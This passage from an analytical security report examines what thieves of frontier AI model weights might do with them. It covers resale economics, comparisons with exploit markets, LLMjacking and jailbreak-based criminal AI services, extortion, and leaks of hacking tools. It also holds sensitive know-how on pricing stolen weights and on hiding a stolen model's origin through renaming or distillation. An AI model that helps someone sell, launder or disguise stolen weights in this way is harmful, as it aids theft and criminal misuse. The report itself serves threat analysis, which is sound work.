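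Fear of being identified should deter a state less from sharing stolen weights than from sharing a nuclear weapon, because identification is less certain and the punishment would probably be milder. That fear may still lead the state to let allies use the model on its own servers instead of giving them a copy, since weights that never leave those servers cannot turn up on someone else's. For a proxy under foreign surveillance, hosting the model would be riskier than handing over a copy, because the proxy's requests would lead investigators to the state's servers.

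## Would stolen weights be sold to criminals?

A state may share stolen weights to help an ally, but a criminal or a corrupt employee would want money for them. There is no public record of anyone selling a leading developer's weights. The closest evidence comes from economic theory, the trade in exploits and the AI services that criminals already pay for.

### Why buyers pay less for a secret they can resell

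Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020), in *Reselling Information*, trace two difficulties in selling information back to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work on the subject. A seller can hardly prove that a secret is valuable without revealing it, and a buyer can copy the secret and resell it.

Buyers can check stolen weights more easily than most stolen secrets, because the seller can run the model and let them try it. But a dishonest seller could secretly forward the buyer's questions to a commercial model, and a successful trial does not show that the file is complete. Criminal forums reduce such risks with escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the money until the buyer has checked the goods. Escrow does not prevent the seller from selling the weights again to others, because nobody can check that the seller has deleted every other copy.

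Ali and colleagues calculate how resale affects the price. In their model, a seller and a buyer who meet divide equally what they gain by trading now instead of waiting. Suppose that the weights are worth $1 million to each buyer. If buyers could not resell, the thief would get $500,000 from each of them. If *k* holders could sell and only one buyer was left, the same bargaining rule would give

price = value / (2 + (*k* − 1) × *m*)

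Here *m* is the rate at which each pair gets a chance to trade, divided by the rate at which the model loses value. If each pair can trade about once a month and the model loses 70 per cent of its value in a year, *m* is about 10. The thief can still get $500,000 from the first buyer. The second pays only about $83,000, because the first buyer now competes with the thief. If a third buyer then appeared unexpectedly, that buyer would pay about $45,000, because three holders would be competing to sell. The thief would make only some of the later sales, so on average the thief would collect a total of about $557,000 instead of $1.5 million. If each pair could trade every day, the second buyer would pay only about $3,300.

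The thief may not get a high price even for the first copy, because a buyer who expects somebody else to buy first will wait for the price to fall. The thief therefore has to pick one buyer and refuse everyone else until that buyer has paid. Ali and colleagues also describe how a seller can collect money from all but one of the buyers before releasing anything, and so earn as much as if nobody could resell. But buyers would have to trust an anonymous thief to have the file and to deliver it later. The Shadow Brokers also asked strangers for money in advance, and their auction raised almost nothing.

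The calculation leaves out buyers who are worse off when others have the same information. A hacking group that uses a stolen model to find software flaws may not want rivals to find the same ones, so it might pay more for an exclusive copy and not resell it. A fraudster who wants the model to write convincing emails would lose less by reselling it.

### What Peter Williams got for eight hacking tools

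The closest existing market to one for stolen weights is the market for zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Peter Williams, a former Trenchant manager who had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, sold the company's tools to a Russian broker. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that he took at least eight exploits or parts of exploits over about three years. Details read out in court pointed to Operation Zero as the buyer, which openly advertises for zero-days and resells them to customers including the Russian government. Williams pleaded guilty, and a court in Washington sentenced him in February 2026.

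Prosecutors said that Williams earned $1.3 million, while the US Justice Department put the contractor's loss at $35 million. He received about $160,000 per item, and less than 4 per cent of the stated loss. The loss is an estimate of the harm to the company, and nobody had offered to pay that amount. Even so, the gap shows that an insider may sell something cheaply even if it was expensive to make.

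TechCrunch reported from court documents that the contracts promised Williams about $4 million, some of it depending on whether the tools worked and on his continued technical support. Such terms protect a buyer who cannot fully judge the goods beforehand. They would be less useful for weights, which need little support once they are running. TechCrunch also reported that Williams later discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. If so, at least one tool had reached another dealer within about three years.

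Advertised prices are much higher than what Williams got. In 2023 Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a complete chain of exploits against iPhones or Android phones. Some of Williams's items were only parts of exploits, which are worth less, and an employee selling stolen goods risks exposure by asking for competing bids.

The RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that an exploit and the flaw it used took an average of 6.9 years to become public, although a quarter became public in less than a year and a half. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile. They thought an exploit's price depended more on its scarcity and usefulness than on the labour of writing it. The figures may not fit every stockpile, because the exploits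 came from a single private source.

A buyer of a good exploit can hope to use it for years, but each attack risks exposing it and getting it patched, so reselling it can destroy its value to the buyer. No patch can disable stolen weights, so their first buyer could sell copies and still have a model that worked as well as before. This should make resale more tempting and later copies cheaper.

### What criminals buy in AI today

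Criminals already buy access to leading AI models, usually from other criminals. In a practice called LLMjacking, hackers steal the accounts or API keys that companies use to reach AI models, then run up bills in the victims' names. A Google investigation, summarised in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), found that some groups specialise in break-ins while others pool the stolen access and sell subscriptions to it.

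One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google thinks the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. A hacker who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The service has announced several outages, which probably happened because victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys.

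Estimates of the usual discount differ. Techzine reports prices 40 to 60 per cent below retail in one large campaign, while Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent in some cases. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, discounts reach 97 per cent, and some sellers replace an account for free if the AI company blocks it. Okta sells products that protect accounts, so it has an interest in publicising the problem, but Google's findings are broadly similar.

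The average price of an AI account on the underground forums that Google monitors more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026). The number of sellers also rose steeply, so demand has probably grown faster than supply. Criminals can download open-weight models for free, but many evidently think commercial models are worth paying for.

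Others sell services that claim to have a criminal model of their own. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. Its seller closed it within months because of the publicity. In *Malla* (2024), Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University examined 212 malicious AI services they had found by October 2023. They found that the services ran on eight models, some open-weight and others commercial models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. They estimated that WormGPT had taken in about $28,000 in two months, a small sum even for a small criminal business.

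The market has grown since then, but many of its products are still other companies' models under a new name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two services called WormGPT that ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described several tools on sale that could help with phishing, malware and the search for software flaws. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examined Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom-built model. SecurityBrief UK reports that it actually relied on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, and that Google closed the accounts it had identified.

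This record of false claims would make genuine stolen weights harder to sell, because experienced buyers would suspect another false claim like Xanthorox's. It also shows that criminals will pay for a model that seems unrestricted, whatever it runs on. Group-IB, a security company, says they can rent models without the usual safeguards, much as they would rent other software.

### What hackers took from Fireworks AI

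In October 2026 hackers twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open-weight models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October the company discovered the first breach, in which someone had used internal credentials to enter a limited number of customer accounts. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

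On 9 November the company corrected this, saying it had found that the breach affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a small number of accounts. Secrets here are passwords and keys that give people or programs access to other systems. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), investigators attributed the breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money.

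The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. The next day, the intruders used that access to reach the machines and run their own program. Greig reports that they got internal data, billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, adds that Fireworks did not say who was responsible for this breach.

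Reports disagree about which breach exposed model material. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the first. The Russian business magazine Инк lists model weights among the data exposed in the second. The Chinese site DoNews mentions unfinished model weights without separating the two breaches. Together, the reports indicate that the breaches exposed some customers' weights, at least some of them incomplete. They don't name the models or say whether "incomplete" means parts of files or models still in training. Nothing in them suggests that the hackers got a complete closed model from a leading developer.

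UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that Fireworks thinks the hackers may have wanted to sell access to language models, so they may not have been looking for models to steal. Инк reports that an attacker almost immediately used at least one set of stolen credentials to publish a malicious extension in the name of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, and that Cursor blocked the last known activity on 1 November. None of these reports mentions anyone offering the incomplete models for sale. That is weak evidence of a lack of buyers, since only weeks had passed and a private sale would leave no public trace.

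A company that hosts models for many customers is still an attractive target, because one break-in can expose private models from all of them. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how the security company Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP's AI service in tests and reached other customers' confidential models. A Wiz researcher said such material could sell for millions of dollars, but he did not describe an actual sale.

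### Would ordinary criminals want the file?

Most criminals would get poor value from a stolen copy of a model they can already use through a hijacked account. Jet Night's customers pay $60 a month and need no hardware. Running a trillion-parameter model takes a server with eight large chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, that server would cost about $17,500 a month, as much as nearly 300 Jet Night subscriptions. The buyer would also have to pay for the weights and find someone able to install them.

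Some criminals steal computing power instead of renting it. In a case from April 2026, an attacker used an exposed GitHub password to enter a company's cloud account. ITmedia reports that the attacker then got the account's limit on Nvidia chips raised and ran several large machines at the company's expense. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an allegedly Chinese espionage group suspected of running open-weight models in hacked cloud accounts, where no AI company can monitor its prompts. Such a group could run stolen weights in the same way. But a victim may notice the bill and shut the machines down, and the thieves would then have to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights to another victim's account.

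Stolen weights would be worth more if the developer did not sell general access to the model. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a criminal could not get it by hijacking an ordinary subscription. A stolen copy would also lack the server-side filters that make a hijacked account less useful for serious crimes. A group that expected to earn millions from new software flaws might pay far more than $17,500 a month for such a copy, although it would still have to worry about others buying the same weights.

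A seller would also have to worry about the police. WormGPT's seller could stop and walk away, but the sale of a leading American model would prompt a national security investigation. The ransomware gang DarkSide drew similar attention in May 2021, when one of its partners attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Within about a week, the gang said it had lost control of its servers and was closing. Criminals often return under another name, so the risk of arrest may do more to raise the price of stolen weights than to prevent their sale.

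### Selling the weights back to their developer

The developer has more to lose from a leak than most criminals could gain from the weights, so a thief may make the most money by threatening to publish or sell them unless the developer pays. The thief can also easily prove the theft, because the developer can compare a piece of the stolen file with its own.

Criminals have begun to extort companies whose models are less famous. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's investigators worked on several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers had taken private models, source code or prompts. One healthcare organisation lost drug research and a model, and the attackers threatened to publish both unless it paid. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) describes another case, in which an AI media company lost source code, prompts and scripts for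 its models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) adds that the victims were in North America and Europe. Google did not report that any of them was a leading AI developer.

The possible payments are large. Suppose publication would cost a developer $1 billion and paying would reduce the chance of it from 80 to 50 per cent. The developer would then break even on that leak by paying $300 million. These figures are invented, but even a tenth of that payment would be more than twenty times what Williams received.

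Paying a ransom would not remove the thief's copy of the weights, and the ransomware group LockBit kept data it had promised to delete. The thief could come back for more money, and other thieves would learn that the developer pays. A payment could also break American law if the thief was under sanctions. Companies increasingly refuse to pay in ordinary extortion cases. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, reported that in the third quarter of 2025 victims paid in only 19 per cent of its cases where data was stolen but not encrypted. A developer whose best model had been stolen might be more willing to pay, but a thief could not count on it.

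### Selling to a state or renting out the model

A state could pay more than ordinary criminals and already has the hardware to run the model. It might also want to keep the copy from its rivals, which would make it a better customer for a seller whose main problem is that buyers can resell the weights. Operation Zero shows that a broker can connect an insider in an allied country with the Russian government. A similar broker could handle weights, though the seller would have to get a file much larger than an exploit out of the developer's network unnoticed.

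AI companies abroad are less likely buyers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that seven laboratories in China had tried to extract Claude's abilities by distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, who used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, these companies will go to great trouble to get what the weights contain. But distillation lets a company improve a model that it can sell as its own, while possessing an American company's weights would be strong evidence against it in court. An intelligence service has no such product to protect, so that risk would matter less to it.

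A criminal could also keep the weights and sell only the model's answers, as Jet Night does with stolen accounts. Subscribers would never receive the file, so they could not resell it, and the developer could not cut the service off by cancelling keys. At the assumed rent, about 300 subscribers paying $60 each would cover the rent on one server, although a few heavy users could overwhelm it. The hacker who supplied Jet Night averaged more than 17 calls a second, which might need several servers if the requests were long.

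Such a service would have to advertise, and its subscribers would have to trust a criminal with a record of everything they asked the model to do. Police could seize the servers and read those records, but they might miss copies of the weights kept elsewhere, which the operators could use to start again. Given Ali and colleagues' calculation, the operators would have good reason to guard the file, because the first subscriber to obtain it could become a competitor.

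A criminal gang's own staff might not share its interest in guarding stolen weights. In September 2022, a person who appears to have been an angry developer for LockBit published the program that the gang used to build its ransomware. Other criminals soon used it in their own attacks without paying LockBit.

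## Would a thief publish a stolen model for everyone?

The developer who gave away LockBit's program in September 2022 gave up the chance to sell it. A thief who published stolen weights would do the same, since few people pay for a file they can download for free. Publishing therefore appeals mainly to thieves who want something other than money, or who have tried to get money and failed.

### Why a thief might publish

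The LockBit developer probably wanted revenge, and an employee of an AI company could have a similar grievance. Other thieves may want attention, as many hackers do, although those who hope to avoid prison would have to use a false name.

Some people publish restricted material because they think everyone should have it. Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, founded Sci-Hub in 2011 to give away research papers that publishers charge for. In 2017 a US court awarded the publisher Elsevier $15 million in damages against the site, but it stayed online and its collection grew to more than 80 million papers. An engineer who felt the same way about AI would only need a way to get the weights out and upload them, and could do it without a buyer, accomplices or servers.

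Criminals may publish after a failed sale. In June 2021 hackers who had stolen source code from the games company Electronic Arts, including code for the football game FIFA 21, offered it for $28 million. They found no buyer, and the company would not pay them to keep the code private. In late July they posted about 750 gigabytes of data, which is more than a trillion-parameter model takes up at 4 bits per parameter. A gang that lives by extortion has a reason to publish even when it earns nothing, because its next victim will take the threat more seriously, but someone who steals only once doesn't have that reason.

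A thief may also publish a model to deflect suspicion. Paras Jha, an American student, and two others created Mirai, a program that hijacked cameras and routers. Jha published its code in September 2016 and later admitted that he did so partly to have an excuse if police found it on his computers. The excuse didn't work, and he pleaded guilty in December 2017. Someone who attacks others with a stolen model might hope for the same cover, because once the weights are public, anyone could have carried out an attack that bears the model's marks. But victims can rarely tell which model wrote a piece of malware, so the thief has less need for this cover.

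Finally, a government could publish a foreign AI company's best model to ruin the company. The damage would probably be smaller than the government hoped, because most large businesses would refuse to run weights they knew to be stolen, and customers who care mainly about price can already choose among legal open-weight models.

### What the thief would lose

A thief who keeps stolen weights secret may be the only one besides the developer who has them. An intelligence service could then use the model to find flaws in other countries' software before most defenders have a comparable tool. If it published the weights, software makers could look for the same flaws and fix them.

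The thief's advantage from exclusive use is temporary, because open-weight models catch up. Suppose they catch up six months after the model's release, and the theft happens one month after release. A thief who published immediately would give up five months of exclusive use. By the fifth month, the thief would lose almost nothing by publishing, but publication would also do the developer little harm, because its customers would soon have a free alternative anyway. A state that wanted to do commercial damage would therefore have to publish early, when its own copy is most valuable.

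The published model might also help the thief's enemies. WannaCry, which North Korea allegedly built from tools the Shadow Brokers had published, infected about a thousand computers at Russia's interior ministry. In early 2022 Conti, a ransomware gang with many Russian members, declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian researcher published its chats and source code. Within weeks, a group called Network Battalion 65 was using a modified version of Conti's program against Russian organisations. LockBit, another ransomware gang, forbade its partners from attacking most former Soviet countries, but people who had downloaded its program could ignore the rule. Kaspersky reported in 2024 that Head Mare, a politically motivated hacking group, was attacking companies in Russia and Belarus with the programs of LockBit and a third gang, Babuk.

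This should worry a government, which has hospitals, banks and ministries to protect. It also gives a criminal gang some reason to hesitate if the gang depends on a government's tolerance, but it wouldn't worry an angry employee much.

### What followed when attackers' tools became public

Mirai searched the internet for devices that still had their factory passwords and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that its operator can order to flood a website with traffic. It first appeared on 1 August 2016, and Jha published the code on 30 September. Three weeks later, the first famous attack by a new user disabled Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of a day. One of the people responsible, a minor at the time, had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation network offline and later pleaded guilty.

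eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* gives the number of infected devices as 200,000 to 300,000 at the end of September, 600,000 at the end of November and about 100,000 at the end of February 2017. SecurityWeek reports a separate count by Level 3, a network operator, which saw the number more than double after the release, to nearly 500,000. The author himself claimed to have had as many as 380,000 before he published. If that was true, the growth to 600,000 was only about 60 per cent.

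Some of the growth also required new work. In late November, Daniel Kaye, a British hacker for hire, used a version of Mirai that exploited a flaw in home routers, and about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost their connections. An employee of a Liberian telephone company had been paying him to attack a competitor. But Kaye and many others could start from a working program. Researchers who examined more than a thousand samples of Mirai found dozens of variants, whose competing operators launched over 15,000 attacks in about five months. Some variants came from the same person, so counting them doesn't give the number of new users. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Fortinet traced four later ones, Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni, to a single author.

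Babuk's code spread more slowly. The ransomware gang had become notorious in April 2021 for an attack on the police department of Washington, DC, and then broke up. In early September, a member who claimed to be dying of cancer posted Babuk's complete source code on a Russian-language forum. By mid-October, a small-time attacker was using a version of it against Microsoft Exchange email servers. The larger effect took more than a year. In May 2023, the security company SentinelOne reported ten families of ransomware, all from the second half of 2022 or the first half of 2023, that drew on Babuk's code for attacking VMware ESXi. ESXi runs many virtual computers on one machine, so an attacker who encrypts it can disable all of them at once. Few criminals knew how to write ransomware for ESXi, and the leak meant they didn't have to. The leak also helped some of Babuk's victims, because it included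 decryption keys that the antivirus company Avast built into a free recovery tool.

The LockBit builder required even less skill, because new users only had to fill in a few settings. A gang called Bl00dy was using it within about a week of the leak. In August 2023, eleven months after the leak, Kaspersky reported that 312 of the 396 LockBit samples it had collected came from the leaked builder. The ransom notes in 77 of the 396 did not mention LockBit, so other groups had evidently made those samples. Many samples kept the default settings, which suggests their users were in a hurry or had little expertise. In June 2024 a new group called Brain Cipher used a descendant of the program to attack an Indonesian government data centre, disrupted more than 200 institutions and demanded $8 million.

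In all three cases new attackers appeared within weeks, and most were less skilled or less well known than the original developers. A published AI model would probably find its first users just as quickly, but fewer people could run it at full size than could run Mirai or the LockBit builder, which needed only an ordinary computer. Publishing a model could still have a greater effect than publishing Mirai in one respect, because one person using a copy of a model doesn't prevent others from using theirs. Mirai's operators competed for the same insecure cameras and routers, and a device captured by one was unavailable to the others.

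Security companies write about leaked tools that somebody has reused, so these three cases overstate how often reuse happens. A model is also useful for far more than crime, and most people who downloaded one would probably do nothing harmful with it.

### Releasing a stolen model under another name

A holder who wants to publish without admitting the theft can pass the model off as original work. The quickest way is to train the stolen weights a little further, rename the model and upload it. This is risky because the developer could still recognise its model by comparing the uploaded weights with its own.

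A developer may also be able to recognise a stolen model by its behaviour. In May 2024 three American students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, as their own work. Within days, the Chinese developers of a model called MiniCPM-Llama3-V showed that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, which they had scanned and labelled themselves and never published. It also made the same mistakes as their model. Two of the students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V. Anyone could download the weights they had copied, so this was plagiarism rather than theft of secret weights, but a developer could use the same test on a disguised copy of a closed model.

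Distillation hides the origin better. The holder trains a new model, perhaps with a different architecture, to predict the same next token as the stolen one. For each position in a text, the training program calculates

loss = − Σ *p*(token) × log *q*(token)

where *p* is the probability that the stolen model gives a token, *q* is the new model's probability for it, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The program then adjusts the new model's weights to reduce the loss, which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. No number in the new file comes directly from the old one, so a comparison of the files would reveal nothing.

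Someone who holds the weights can distil a model much more easily than a customer can. If the stolen model gives "flood" a probability of 60 per cent and "storm" 30 per cent, the holder sees both figures, while a customer usually sees only the word the model picked. The holder can also read the reasoning that developers hide from customers and ask as many questions as the hardware allows, without the risk of a blocked account. But training the new model still takes a great deal of computing power.

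A state that wants to damage a rival's business would do better to disguise the release than to dump the weights openly, because companies could then adopt the model without knowing that it came from stolen weights. An intelligence service could also run the stolen model in secret and give a domestic company only its answers as training data. This is speculation, and no public evidence shows that anyone has done it. It would be very hard to prove, because the resulting model would look much like one made by distillation through ordinary accounts, which the United States already accuses Chinese companies of doing.

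### The allegations against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The accusation concerns answers the companies obtained through accounts and resellers, not stolen weights. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies described the practice as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They claimed the six had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

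SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the advisory's claims by company. Moonshot allegedly used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. MiniMax supposedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies also described "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access and conceal where requests come from. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and used prompts that got a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

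Outsiders would need the American companies' account records to check most of these details. Some of the traffic through transfer stations is also unrelated to distillation. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, reports that their customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, because people in China cannot buy American AI services directly. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they inferred this without direct evidence of state direction.

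Part of the case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies reportedly linked its campaign to the training of V3 and R1 and listed Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the targets. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three existed. Their answers could have gone into later updates, but they can't explain the $5.6 million training cost DeepSeek reported for the original V3, a figure the agencies call misleading. Older GPT-4 models, which are also on the list, could have contributed. DeepSeek had also said in its own report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

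The evidence about Kimi K3 is the easiest to examine, because users can question the model. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused K3's developer, Moonshot, of building an internal platform for distilling American models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 sometimes called itself Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found this in a significant share of its answers. A model can pick up this habit from Claude conversations posted online, so it suggests a distillation campaign but doesn't prove one. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the US claims.

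Moonshot denied that K3 was a copy. According to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*, Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business operations, credited K3's performance to three techniques developed in-house: a training method that gets more out of the same data, a more efficient way of processing long texts, and a new way of passing information between layers. But a company can develop all three and still train its model partly on Claude's answers.

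After the September advisory, none of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment, but the Chinese government replied the next day. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the Commerce Ministry's statement in full. The ministry called the accusations baseless, described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said American developers also distil Chinese models extensively. It also objected to geographical restrictions in American user agreements and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. The state newspaper Global Times, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

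The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies agreed that it can be legitimate. The dispute is over fake accounts, evasion of blocks and breaches of the terms of use, which the ministry's statement did not specifically deny. In February Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges and more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which makes it hard to believe that none of this happened. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and we can't tell from its figures how much the exchanges improved any particular model.

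### How much copied ability reaches the public

All six companies have published the weights of at least some of their models, so anything they gain by distillation can end up in weights that anyone may download. That gain is hard to measure. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.03 per cent of a training set of 20 trillion. But a small amount of the right data can make a large difference at the end of training. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that training much smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, had made them far better at mathematics.

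Distillation can't account for everything in K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June and had to shut it off for more than two weeks of that month, so Moonshot had little time to use it before presenting K3 on 16 July. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, which it would hardly have needed if copying answers were enough. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi says distillation is clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story", and estimates that K3 was about six months behind the best closed models. He also notes that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That counts against a sudden jump from copying Fable. Copying may still be important, because if earlier Chinese models also relied on distillation, the trend already includes its effect.

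Lawfare cites a similar estimate from DeepSeek, which put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier. Publishing stolen weights would remove that delay. It would also give the public abilities that developers try to withhold from ordinary customers, which makes them harder to copy from a model's answers. Semafor's *View* judged K3 far worse than the leading models at finding security flaws, one of the abilities that would make a stolen model most dangerous.

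Not everyone can run a model, even after it is published. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would not fit on a server with eight H200 chips, even at 4 bits per parameter. Huang said K3's size was why Moonshot did not install it on customers' own machines. Smaller models distilled from K3 could give people with ordinary hardware some of its abilities.

### Which thieves are likeliest to publish

An insider or early recipient acting out of conviction, anger or a wish for attention is most likely to publish, because such a person gains little from being the only one to have the model and has no national interest to protect. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks fit this pattern, although the leakers' motives are uncertain. Extortionists are the next most likely, if the developer refuses to pay. Outside hackers can also release a model within days, as happened with NovelAI. A criminal with a willing buyer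 would rather sell first, but might publish later, once competition between sellers has made further copies nearly worthless.

A state is the least likely thief to publish a stolen model openly, particularly if it has the chips to run the model and many computers that others could use it to attack. A poorer state with less to lose might care less about that danger, but it would also need the money from a sale more. If a state did publish, it would probably pose as hackers or release the model under another model's name, so outsiders could easily miss the release or blame someone else.

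Insiders and extortionists are probably more likely than states to publish a stolen model, judging by their motives and a few similar leaks. A percentage for any of them would be a guess. The known AI leaks leave out any thief who kept quiet. The evidence on states is weaker still, because the best candidate for a state that dumped stolen tools is the Shadow Brokers, and it has never become clear who they were.

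## What does the record of nuclear cascade forecasts teach?

People who warn about stolen AI models often draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Officials have long feared that if one country built a bomb, several others would build their own. Political scientists call this a proliferation cascade, a term that covers any case in which one actor's getting a capability causes or enables several others to get it. Governments and scholars have forecast nuclear cascades since the 1950s, long enough to compare the forecasts with what happened.

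A new nuclear state threatens its rivals, which may want a bomb to deter it. It also makes the bomb look like something an important country ought to have. Graham recalls in *Avoiding the Tipping Point* that the British prime minister Harold Macmillan said in 1958 that nuclear weapons put Britain "in the position of a great power". Each new nuclear state also weakens the norm against having the bomb, so governments that had abstained because others did may reconsider.

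The best-known warning came from US President John F. Kennedy, who was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons. Kennedy said this could happen "unless we are successful" in the test ban talks, though people often quote him as making a plain prediction. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August.

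*The Nuclear Tipping Point* (Campbell, Einhorn and Reiss, 2004) revived the question forty years later. It examines eight countries that had gone without nuclear weapons: Egypt, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Turkey. Campbell, Einhorn and Reiss warn that a change in the international environment could lead such countries to rush to acquire nuclear weapons, or a "hedge", the ability to build them quickly later. According to Graham's review, they thought the tipping point was not near but that the process might be very hard to stop once it became visible.

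None of the eight is known to have a bomb today, even though North Korea, a neighbor of South Korea and Japan, tested one in 2006. But the publisher's summary lists Syria among the "long-term stalwarts" of non-proliferation, when work had probably already begun on the reactor there that Israel later bombed.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The number of nuclear-armed states has grown slowly:

| End of | Nuclear-armed states | Change since the previous row |
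|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 2 | United States, Soviet Union |
| 1959 | 3 | Britain |
| 1969 | 6 | France, China, Israel |
| 1979 | 7 | India |
| 1989 | 9 | South Africa, Pakistan |
| 1999 | 8 | South Africa dismantled its bombs |
| 2009 | 9 | North Korea |
| 2019 | 9 | None |

The dates for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan are estimates, because all three built their first weapons in secret. The table dates India from its first test, in 1974. It leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and had given them all up by the end of 1996. Kennedy had feared there would be ten nuclear states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By this count, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975.

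In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) compared six decades of such forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts with what happened. A month before Kennedy spoke, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him that at least eight more countries might get the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did so in that time, and India and South Africa followed later. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton named eight countries that might get the bomb between 1975 and 1985 and 16 more that might follow by 1995, for a possible total of 32 nuclear-armed countries. Of those 24 countries, only Pakistan and South Africa ever built a bomb. They were also the only two to build one among the ten countries that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) listed in 1975 as having both the potential and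 an incentive.

Yusuf calculates that if every country that forecasters once considered a leading suspect had acquired nuclear weapons, the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009. It had nine. Every country that built a bomb had been on at least one forecaster's list beforehand, but the lists were so long that this is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

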